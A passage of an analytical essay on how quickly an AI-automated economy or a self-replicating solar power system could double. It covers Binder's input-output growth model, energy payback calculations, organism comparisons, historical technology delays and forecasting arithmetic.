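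If machine output is m, electricity output has to be 0.2m. The two industries then hold m + 3 × 0.2m = 1.6m of machines between them. For that stock to grow at a rate λ (the r of the doubling-time formula), the economy needs 1.6m × λ of new machines a year, and it makes m. So

1.6λ = 1

which gives λ = 0.625 a year and a doubling time of 1.1 years. If a tenth of the machines wore out every year, the rate would fall to 0.525. An economy that started with too many power stations would grow more slowly until it had built enough machine shops to match.

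Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries:

x = Ax + Dx + λBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up, such as steel and electricity, Dx is the equipment that replaces what has worn out, and λBx is the new equipment they need to grow. All the industries can grow at the same rate for only one value of λ, which is the fastest growth rate that an economy using these production methods can sustain. The method comes from von Neumann.

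Binder then adds robots and computing to the table as two more industries. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four workers, because it works around the clock. An AI server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on how much computing is needed to do a human brain's work, and plausible estimates of that span a factor of 10,000. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. But in the series, that rise lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to a little over two years when plants run as they do now.

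### From one year to seven months

The table gives the main results, which all assume that the economy reinvests everything. "Emergency output" is what plant managers tell the Census Bureau they could produce in a national emergency.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, plants running as they do now | 0.56 | 15 months |
| 2017 methods, emergency output | 0.79 | 11 months |
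| The same, with costlier mining and construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Emergency output, without equipment that serves only human workers | 1.15 | 7 months |
| The same, but all-electric and powered by present solar panels | 0.48 | 17 months |
| Best methods of any period since 1947, with other improvements | 1.69–1.84 | about 5 months |

The first three rows support the headline figure of about a year, which matches Forethought's rougher estimate. People consume about four-fifths of what today's economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

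One reader of the series asked who would buy the goods if the economy doubled every month and someone had to want a new car every other day. Another answered that states in an arms race could use any amount of production. The tables show only how fast an economy could grow, so they cannot settle whether anyone would want it to.

The seven-month figure comes from removing things that only people need, such as offices, canteens and payroll departments. It seems to leave out construction delays. With the shortest delays Binder thinks automated builders could achieve, the same economy grows at a rate of 0.88 a year and doubles in nine and a half months.

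With cheap robot labour, some older production methods could let the economy copy itself faster than current ones. Since 1947, US industry has saved labour by using more machinery per unit of output. A steel mill that needed fifty workers might now need five, along with much more equipment. This made sense when workers were expensive, but it more than halved the rate at which the economy could copy itself. Binder found 97 goods similar enough to compare across the decades and had a computer choose the best production method for each from five different years. The last row shows the result. The comparison is crude for goods whose nature has changed, and Binder's central range for existing or past technology is wider, at four to eight months.

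Construction delays become more important as growth speeds up. Suppose each dollar of equipment makes k dollars of new equipment a year, but everything takes τ years to build. Then

λ = k × e^(−λτ)

A delay of half a year lowers the growth rate from 1 to 0.70 when k = 1, and from 10 to 2.65 when k = 10. With that delay, making the equipment ten times as productive speeds up growth less than fourfold.

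The amount people invest has only a weak effect on the slow start that Binder expects. In a simple version of Binder's model, investors put a fixed share of current US output into an automated sector, which then reinvests all it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13%, and in about twelve if they put in only 0.1%, because the automated sector's own growth soon matters far more than what investors add.

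### Why energy comes first

Mining gets harder as the best deposits run out, but this hardly slows growth in the model. An economy ten times the present size would mine copper ore about a third as rich as today's and need 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Realistic increases in the equipment needed to mine metals lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year.

Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the oil reserves. Coal would last longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Binder therefore models an economy that runs entirely on solar electricity. That economy grows at a rate of 0.48 a year, less than half the rate with fossil fuels. Binder's article puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one, because it keeps the methods of 2017, including offices.

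To find what slows growth most, Binder calculates each industry's payback time, which is how long it must run to make enough of its own product to build a copy of itself, including what its suppliers use. The energy payback time for present solar panels is 1.6 years. An economy powered by these panels would take at least 13 months to double, even if nothing else limited its growth.

The whole economy may grow much more slowly than one industry's payback time allows. In the two-industry example, $3 of machines takes $0.60 of electricity to make, so electricity has a payback time of 0.6 years. That alone would allow a growth rate of 1.67 a year, more than two and a half times the true rate of 0.625. The gap is wider in the US data. With fossil fuels, oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, 41 days, which would allow a doubling time of four weeks, but the whole economy takes seven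 months to double.

### A power system designed to copy itself

The fourth part of the series is about how short the payback time of solar power could become after decades of engineering, without atomic-scale manufacturing. Most of a current solar panel's mass helps it survive 25 years outdoors. If the number of panels doubles every few weeks, any one panel soon becomes a negligible share of the total, so it makes sense to build cheap panels that last a year. Binder's July 2026 interview with Moorhouse also covered disposable infrastructure.

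Binder's panel is a plastic film weighing 100 grams per square metre, similar to the sheeting that farmers lay over soil. Machines would unroll it on the ground and fix it with steel staples. It contains two half-micrometre layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. At a sunny site the film would receive 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. At 25% efficiency, and after losing a fifth of its output to dust, heat and other causes, it would deliver 40 watts per square metre. Making a square metre takes 4.1 megajoules, which the film would generate in 28 hours.

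Recovering the energy used to build the rest of the system takes longer. The next table covers a design that stores power for the night and transmits electricity 1,000 km.

| Part | Energy to make it (MJ per watt delivered) | Time to repay that energy |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 0.572 | 6.6 days |
| Storage | 0.174 | 2.0 days |
| Whole system | 0.90 | 10.4 days |

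Most of the energy goes into aluminium wire and the steel towers that carry it. If people used the power where the panels produced it, the payback time would be 4.3 days with storage and 1.7 days without. Sending the power 3,000 km would raise the payback time to 28 days, even with storage. A line without storage has to carry the midday peak and carries nothing at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much conductor for the same average power. Beyond a distance somewhere between 500 and 1,000 km, that extra metal takes more energy to make than batteries would.

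The batteries turn iron ore into iron when they charge and let the iron rust when they discharge. They waste about 45% of the energy, compared with 10 to 15% for lithium-ion batteries, but they need roughly a tenth as much manufactured material for the energy they store. Obtaining iron ore takes almost no energy, so Binder accepts the waste and adds more panels.

The second law of thermodynamics limits how much better chemistry could shorten the payback time, because it sets a minimum energy for turning natural raw materials into each product. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice this minimum, and they have barely improved in decades. If every material took only the minimum energy, the payback time for the 1,000 km system would be 3.4 days.

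### Adding the factories

A system that generates as much energy in 10.4 days as it took to make, and uses all of that energy to make more of itself, grows at a continuous rate of 1/10.4 per day and doubles every 7.2 days. This calculation leaves out the energy needed to build smelters, factories and trucks. The omission hardly matters in a slow-growing economy, because a smelter makes metal for decades and the energy used to build it is spread over all that metal. It matters more when growth is fast, because most smelters are new and have made little metal.

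Binder measures each plant by its breakeven time, the time it must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build and produces metal worth 62 terajoules a year, so it breaks even in about 16 days. If the industry grows by a fraction λ a day, it has to add the same fraction of new plants. Building them then takes λ × b times as much energy as passes through the existing ones, where b is the breakeven time. A production step that would add t days to the payback time therefore adds

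t × (1 + λb)

Adding up all 36 steps gives a payback time of 10.4 + 154λ days. The growth rate multiplied by the payback time must equal one, so

154λ² + 10.4λ = 1

The positive solution is

λ = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) / (2 × 154) ≈ 0.054 per day

and the doubling time is 0.69 / 0.054, or 13 days. At that speed the factories add 8.3 days to the payback time, almost as much as the power system itself. Aluminium smelting contributes most to the 154, followed by the fabrication of steel towers and of the silicon switches in the power converters.

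The doubling time depends on when energy is spent as well as how much. When the power supply is growing at rate λ, energy spent τ days before a panel starts work counts e^(λτ) times as much, because less was available then. Binder expects delays in making the panels and lines to average 2.4 days. Copper takes a week to refine, but they use little of it, and a field finished at sunset can't generate power until morning. Most factories would take two to three weeks to build and the hottest furnaces up to five, partly because their linings crack if they heat up too fast. These delays raise the doubling time from 13 to 16 days.

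| Design | Doubling time without delays | Doubling time with delays |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 13 days | 16 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 19 days | 23 days |

These figures assume that all the factories are close together. If transport takes up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain, the doubling times for all four designs still fall between about ten days and a month.

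### How wrong could the estimate be?

The AI model Claude helped design the power system, sized the factories and estimated their construction times. Binder compared the ten most important factories with the matching industries in the US accounts. Per unit of throughput, existing plants take one to six times as much energy to build as most of these factories would. Existing trucks take 19 times as much, mainly because the trucks in the design would never stand idle. With the equipment that US industry uses, the 1,000 km design with storage doubles in 32 days instead of 13, not counting construction delays.

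Binder's equation also shows how larger errors would affect the doubling time. If every factory took ten times as much energy to build, 154 would become 1,540, and the doubling time would rise to 31 days. The effect is modest because slower growth gives each factory longer to make up the energy used to build it. If the energy estimates were right but every factory took 168 days to build, as Tesla's Shanghai car plant did, the doubling time would be about 32 days. With both errors, it would be about eight weeks. So the conclusion that solar power could double within weeks, or at most a couple of months, holds even if the AI's estimates contain large errors.

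Binder's estimate holds only if every part works. Nobody yet makes the double-layer perovskite cells on a large scale. The battery's catalyst has to last a year (8,760 hours), but has so far lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder names a fallback for the catalyst that lowers efficiency only slightly, but none for the panels. With present silicon panels, the energy payback time would again be about a year.

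Materials would also run short quickly. Expanding the system to 100 terawatts, five or six times the world's present energy use, would take more iodine and caesium than all known reserves contain. Seawater holds plenty of iodine, and Binder thinks a panel without caesium should be possible. Copper and tin would become scarce later. Even with enough materials, a power supply that started at present world energy use and doubled every 16 days would need panels on all the Earth's land in less than five months.

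The most important limit is still that the design covers only power. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but that the longer supply chains of vehicles, robots and chips might. In the calculation from the US accounts, making energy entirely free raised the seven-month economy's growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which shortened its doubling time to five and a half months. The economy would therefore still take months to double until engineers redesigned machine tools, steelworks and everything else as thoroughly as Binder redesigned solar power.

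### Chips as the missing piece

Readers' strongest objections to the series were about chips. One reader thought that advanced chip production would plausibly be the main obstacle even to yearly doubling. Commenting as djbinder, Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that industry can compensate for long lead times by starting more production earlier. But Binder had not looked into chips in detail and acknowledged that the accounts might hide a shortage within a broader industry. Binder also assumed that AI needs about as much computing as a human brain, and agreed that if it needed a thousand times more, growth could slow considerably until the technology improved.

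Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people will limit how fast chip factories can expand over the next decade. The shortage is a good reason to expect slow growth before full automation, but robots and AI would remove it in Binder's scenario.

Equipment is a harder problem. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* considers a world where AI does all the office work but has no humanoid robots. It points to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest patterns on chips. ASML makes about 65 of its most advanced machines a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months. Binder assumes robots are available, and they might shorten those times. If they didn't, chips would raise the same difficulty as mines. To have enough machines in 18 months, an economy doubling every year would have to start building 2.8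 times as many as it currently needs, and one doubling every 16 days about 20 billion times as many.

Chip production may not prevent yearly doubling, but extending the solar result to the whole economy requires showing how to build chip factories in weeks.

Another reader's rough calculation covers more than power. It starts with a machine shop that makes its own machines and would take about a year to double with human staff. Running day and night and using shorter-lived equipment shortens this somewhat. The largest gain comes from making everything five times smaller, because many processes then run about five times faster. Together, these changes cut the estimated doubling time to about five weeks. The tiny shops would multiply first and build full-sized goods later. But the reader pointed out that ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way, and a machine shop is also much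 simpler than an economy that makes its own chips.

### Algae, nanotechnology and the rat

Algae double far faster than the solar design. But Binder points out that they can't generate electricity, support large structures or send energy over long distances, and concludes that nothing like them could power a real economy.

That is slightly too strong, because people could dry algae and burn them in power stations. The fast-growing alga that yields a little over 40 grams per square metre a day would provide about 9 watts of heat per square metre, and perhaps 4 watts of electricity. Binder's plastic film would deliver 40 watts of electricity per square metre. The alga can double its population in two hours, but it would supply about a tenth as much power from the same land, before subtracting the energy needed to dry it.

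Nanotechnology might grow as fast as algae and be as useful as machines. Binder argues that it would still face the physical limits of batteries and wires, so a nanotechnological economy that stored power and moved it across a continent would also take weeks to double. If it could do everything where the sunlight fell, the thickness of the solar panels would set the limit, and Binder can't rule out that the energy supply would double in several days.

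On energy alone, a thin enough film could double even faster. If a film five thousandths of a millimetre thick took as much energy per kilogram to make as Binder's panel and delivered the same 40 watts per square metre, it would generate the energy used to make it in about an hour and a half and could double in an hour. This doubling time matches the figure Yudkowsky and Soares take from Drexler. The calculation assumes that assembly takes no time and that all the film's power goes into making more film, leaving none for the rest of the economy.

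Binder's estimate of 16 days for the solar design falls between the doubling times of Forethought's fruit flies and rats. It covers only the power supply, whereas Forethought used the rat to estimate how fast machines able to rebuild a whole economy could multiply. The match therefore gives little support for using animals as a guide, even though Binder's arithmetic is independent of Forethought's (Davidson did comment on drafts of the series). For a whole economy using methods that industry has already tried, Binder's range is four to eight months, about three to six times as long as a rat population takes to double.

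The causes of the two growth rates also have little in common. How fast rats multiply depends on litter size and how soon the young can breed. The solar design's speed depends heavily on how far the power has to travel. Moving the panels next to the factories shortens its doubling time from 16 days to 10, an effect no one could have predicted from studying rats.

The figure's agreement with Forethought's range of two days to six weeks is probably a coincidence. A doubling time picked at random between an hour and ten years, with each tenfold step equally likely, would land in that range more than a quarter of the time. Binder's calculation is good evidence that a power supply could double in weeks, and that evidence doesn't depend on how quickly rat populations double.

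## How much a proven possibility should change a forecast

Binder's solar design suggests that a power supply could double in weeks, and fruit flies prove that populations of small animals can double in days. A forecaster also needs to know how likely anyone is to build an industry that grows that fast, and when. Proof that something is possible helps only a little with either question.

When Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview in September 2026, he complained that Binder's work shows something is possible but not how likely it is. He didn't estimate that likelihood himself. In the same thread, he guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is about one in ten million, so he evidently sees no conflict between accepting the possibility and expecting little danger soon.

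Grilo's objection is mostly fair. Binder's doubling time of about a year depends on AI that can do all the work and on people who reinvest what it makes. He also points to rivalry between countries and argues that regulation and slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion. But he puts no probability on any of this. He writes that nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter by comparison. A forecaster could therefore accept his doubling time and still be wrong by 20 years about when the doubling starts.

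A simple formula shows how much a proof can add:

P(built by year t) = P(possible) × P(built by year t, if possible)

An existence proof raises the first factor on the right to one. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that industry could ever double in under a month, and a 10% chance that someone will build such an industry by 2050 if it can exist. The forecast is 5%, and a proof would raise it to 10%. A forecaster who was already 95% sure of the possibility would move only from 9.5% to 10%. These numbers are invented, but in general a proof mainly changes the forecasts of people who doubted the possibility.

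Fruit flies should change the forecast less than that, because a fly isn't an industry. If they raise the first forecaster's 50% to 60%, the forecast rises from 5% to 6%. An example from nature could also raise the second factor, if engineers can learn from how it works. The history of technology gives some idea of how much that helps.

### Aircraft, rockets and satellites

People have always known that things heavier than air can fly, because birds do. As the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* notes, inventors spent centuries trying to build flying machines. Leonardo da Vinci drew some in the 1480s, more than 400 years before the Wright brothers flew. Many early designs had flapping wings. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley drew a craft that, like aeroplanes but unlike birds, had fixed wings for lift and a separate means of propulsion. Wilbur Wright still learned from birds. He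 saw that buzzards keep their balance by twisting their wing tips, and he built an aircraft with wings that twisted too.

Rockets had no model in nature, so Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, used physics. His equation gives the speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ is its mass without it. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 km/s, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the burn. Hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s, so the fuelled rocket must weigh 12 times as much as the empty one. Gunpowder gives about 1 km/s, which raises the ratio to 73,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell in 1903 that liquid fuel would work and gunpowder wouldn't, although nobody had yet flown a liquid-fuelled rocket.

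The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke likewise reasoned from known physics. A satellite 36,000 km above the equator circles the Earth once a day and so stays over the same spot. In 1945, Clarke proposed that three such satellites could relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world. He imagined them as crewed space stations, but smaller electronics later made the crews unnecessary.

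| Technology | Early reasoning | First success | Delay | What engineers had to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Cayley, 1799 | Wright brothers, 1903 | 104 years | Steering in three dimensions, efficient propellers, a light petrol engine |
| Space rocket | Tsiolkovsky, 1903 | German V-2, 1944 | 41 years | Powerful fuel pumps, engine cooling, automatic guidance |
| Satellite in a fixed position | Clarke, 1945 | Syncom 3, 1964 | 19 years | Large rockets, transistors, solar cells |
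| Cell that makes all its own parts | *Towards synthesis of a minimal cell*, 2006 | None by July 2026 | 20 years so far | Ribosomes and reliable inheritance, both still missing |

Epoch AI's delays for rockets and satellites depend on what counts as success. The V-2 left the atmosphere for a few minutes and fell back. Tsiolkovsky was interested in space travel, and no spacecraft escaped the Earth's gravity until 1959, 56 years after his calculation. Clarke's near-global network was not in place until 1969, a delay of 24 years instead of 19.

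Epoch AI used both cases to show that people can work out a future technology from physics. It acknowledged that it had chosen them for that purpose, and that the record might look much worse if every failed attempt were included. The selection also distorts the delays, because the delay can't be measured for a technology that nobody has finished. Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that the Sun runs on fusion, and a century later no power station ran on it. NASA's design for a self-copying lunar factory dates from the early 1980s and has not been built. Adding those two and the synthetic cell to the three successes gives a list that is half unfinished. That list is hand-picked too, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate either.

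A prediction can look more successful than it was. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the world's books, about 10¹⁵ bits, would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide if each bit took 100 atoms. He thought 100 was a safe estimate because DNA uses about 50. Yudkowsky and Soares say technology has come remarkably close, since a two-terabyte memory card holds one fifty-seventh as many bits. But the card measures 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres, about 80,000 times the volume of Feynman's cube. Even if the memory chips filled only a tenth of the card, they would store information several hundred thousand times less densely than he proposed. Feynman was right to infer from DNA that such density was possible, but more than 60 years later ordinary memory is still far from reaching it.

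Yudkowsky and Soares accept that sceptics have often been right that a technology was further away than enthusiasts believed, but think sceptics go wrong when they say "never". The cases above fit that description well, though someone forecasting the next ten years may care more that sceptics have often been right about timing.

### Building a cell from parts

Synthetic cells are the most relevant case because they would have to copy themselves, while aircraft and satellites don't. *Towards synthesis of a minimal cell* (2006) said it was by then conceivable to build a chemical system that copies itself and evolves when fed only small molecules. Bacteria already do this, and biologists had spent decades learning to rebuild the individual processes involved from purified components.

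Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, set out to combine such processes when she opened her laboratory in 2016. In July 2026 her team announced SpudCell, a bubble of fatty membrane that grows, copies its DNA and divides. According to Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides*, the team adapted a DNA-copying system from other laboratories and added a commercial kit of 36 enzymes for making proteins. A modified protein in the membrane attracts smaller bubbles filled with supplies. Nobody could reproduce the internal scaffold that helps natural cells divide, so the team made proteins crowd together on the membrane until it bent and split.

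SpudCell still can't make its own ribosomes, so its supplies include ribosomes from *E. coli*. Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* reports that the cells falter after five rounds of division. By then, only about 30% have all seven DNA circles in the genome. One cell would have 32 descendants after five divisions, about ten of them with the full genome. If the losses continued at that rate, fewer than 1% would have the full genome after 20 divisions.

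Ribosomes may be the hardest part to add. Each contains more than 50 proteins, and in bacteria about a third of all ribosomes are making parts for other ribosomes. Nobody had built a working one from scratch by July 2026, according to Science News' *No, SpudCells aren't alive*. Every drop of pond water contains cells that copy themselves, but 20 years after the idea of building one became conceivable, scientists had a cell that could do so only if people supplied its ribosomes, its most complicated component.

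This record is less relevant to proposals that start from living organisms, which already have ribosomes. Both the engineered flies and the plan of Yudkowsky and Soares start this way. The synthetic cell is a better guide to machines made from new materials, whose designers would have no ribosomes to use and nothing in nature to copy part by part.

Adamala compared SpudCell to the Wright brothers' first aircraft and a modern cell to a Boeing Dreamliner, which first flew 106 years later, though she didn't mean the comparison as a schedule. Live Science's *Scientists just created the most lifelike cell ever made in a lab* quotes an estimate that it will take at least a couple of decades before biology could replace petrochemicals, which is a much smaller task than replacing industry.

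### Averaging a fly with a factory

Forecasters who want to give organisms a little weight, without treating them as a prediction, could average an organism's doubling time with others. The weights in this example are only illustrative, and nobody in this debate has proposed them. The example combines one year for an automated economy, two years for the recent growth of solar panels and electric cars, and three days for a fruit fly population, which is near the slow end of the laboratory range.

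Because the numbers differ so much, a geometric average suits them better than an ordinary one:

T = T₁^w₁ × T₂^w₂ × T₃^w₃

The weights w add up to one. With equal weights, the result is the cube root of 365 × 730 × 3, or about 93 days. If the fly gets a tenth of the weight and the other two share the rest equally, the result is about 308 days. The table repeats the calculation with other organisms.

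| Organism | Its doubling time | Average with equal weights | Average with a tenth of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae | 2 hours | 28 days | 216 days |
| Fruit fly | 3 days | 93 days | 308 days |
| Rat | 46 days | 231 days | 405 days |
| Human | 18 years | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |
| None | – | 516 days | 516 days |

With equal weights and the same two industrial figures in every row, changing the organism moves the answer from four weeks to more than three years. A forecaster who picks the fly because it has a brain, or the rat because it is stronger, largely determines the result by that choice. Past data can't be used to set the weight either, because nobody has yet seen a fully automated economy whose growth they could compare with a fly's.

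The kind of average affects the forecast just as much. With equal weights, the ordinary average of 365, 730 and three days is 366 days, and the geometric average is about three months. Averaging the growth rates and converting back gives about nine days, because the fly's rate is so much higher than the others.

Averaging also hides what the forecaster is unsure about. Someone who gives each of the three comparisons a one-in-three chance of being right should expect a doubling time of either about three days or at least a year. Ninety-three days is a poor summary of that view because none of the comparisons supports it. Keeping the probabilities separate is more honest, and it keeps visible the question of how likely the fly's speed is.

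### Leaving room for short doubling times

A more modest use of biology is to keep forecasters from ruling out short doubling times, since no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 1% chance that industry will eventually double within a month, then sees a design that is ten times as likely to appear if this is true as if it is false. The probability rises to about 9%. The fly is a reason to start above zero, but it doesn't help a forecaster choose between 1% and 5%.

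Shulman, Denain and Ho all use organisms in roughly this way, and Binder's growth estimates wouldn't change if algae didn't exist.

Forethought goes further and bases its fastest possible doubling time on animals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect technology to exceed biology, but they treat the time needed to invent that technology as a separate question. The closest to a prediction is the statement, in the introduction to Shulman's 80,000 Hours interview, that a doubling every few months "could be a conservative estimate". A doubling time of three months is about 30 times longer than a fly population's, so even this estimate is a large reduction from the organism's speed. The introduction doesn't explain the size of the reduction, and the proponent of engineered flies makes no reduction.

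### How far AI could shorten the wait

All the historical delays occurred when humans did the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI systems doing research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that rate, the 104 years from Cayley to the Wrights would shrink to about ten, and Clarke's 19 years to about two.

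History offers some support for this, because hardly anyone was working on the problem for much of each delay. The Wrights took up flight seriously in 1899 and flew four years later. The German army began its rocket programme in 1932, and its V-2 reached space 12 years later. In 1959, engineers at the aerospace company Hughes began designing what became Syncom, and Syncom 3 reached its fixed position five years later. If neglect caused most of the delay, a large supply of cheap researchers could remove most of it.

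But these teams were quick partly because others had already made what they needed. The Wrights could build a light engine because carmakers had spent years improving petrol engines, and Hughes had transistors and large rockets. AI researchers would have to develop the missing pieces as well. They could work on many at once, which would help a lot unless one piece had to exist before anyone could test the next, as with rockets and satellites.

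Physical tests would also take as long as before. If thinking took up half of the 41 years before the V-2, AI that thinks a hundred times as fast would still need almost 21 years. If thinking took up nine-tenths, the AI would need about four and a half years. Nobody knows the share, and it surely differs from one technology to the next.

Adamala found the method of dividing SpudCell in a German laboratory's published work on how proteins bend membranes. An AI that had read all the literature might have suggested it years earlier. But her team also spent a long time adjusting genes and concentrations until systems from different laboratories worked together, and each adjustment needed an experiment.

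Forethought guesses that robot technology currently doubles in efficiency every one to four years. Going from a one-year doubling time to a fly's two days takes 7.5 doublings in efficiency, or roughly 7.5 to 30 years at that pace, if no physical limit gets in the way first. Research ten times as fast would cut this to between nine months and three years. At the short end, however, factories couldn't keep up with the new designs. Industry that starts with a one-year doubling time can't double even once in nine months unless it is already using the new designs, and it has to build the improved machines with the old ones.

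Shulman notes that the price of solar panels has fallen from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1, and he thinks roughly another tenfold improvement would allow energy supply to double in a month. The price halved about every six and a half years over those 70 years, so another tenfold fall would take about 21 years at that rate. A forecast of monthly doubling soon after human-level AI therefore relies heavily on AI research being much faster than ours, and duckweed's fast growth is not evidence that it will be.

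Past growth can't settle the matter. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, the economist Matt Clancy pointed out that earlier transformative technologies arrived without explosive growth, and that economists don't usually attribute past accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence, which is what AI would bring. He still allowed some chance of explosive growth. Synthetic cells could provide more direct evidence. For 20 years, people have been unable to make one that builds its own ribosomes. If AI systems soon did, forecasters would have one measured case of how much AI shortens the time between having a living example and building a working replicator.
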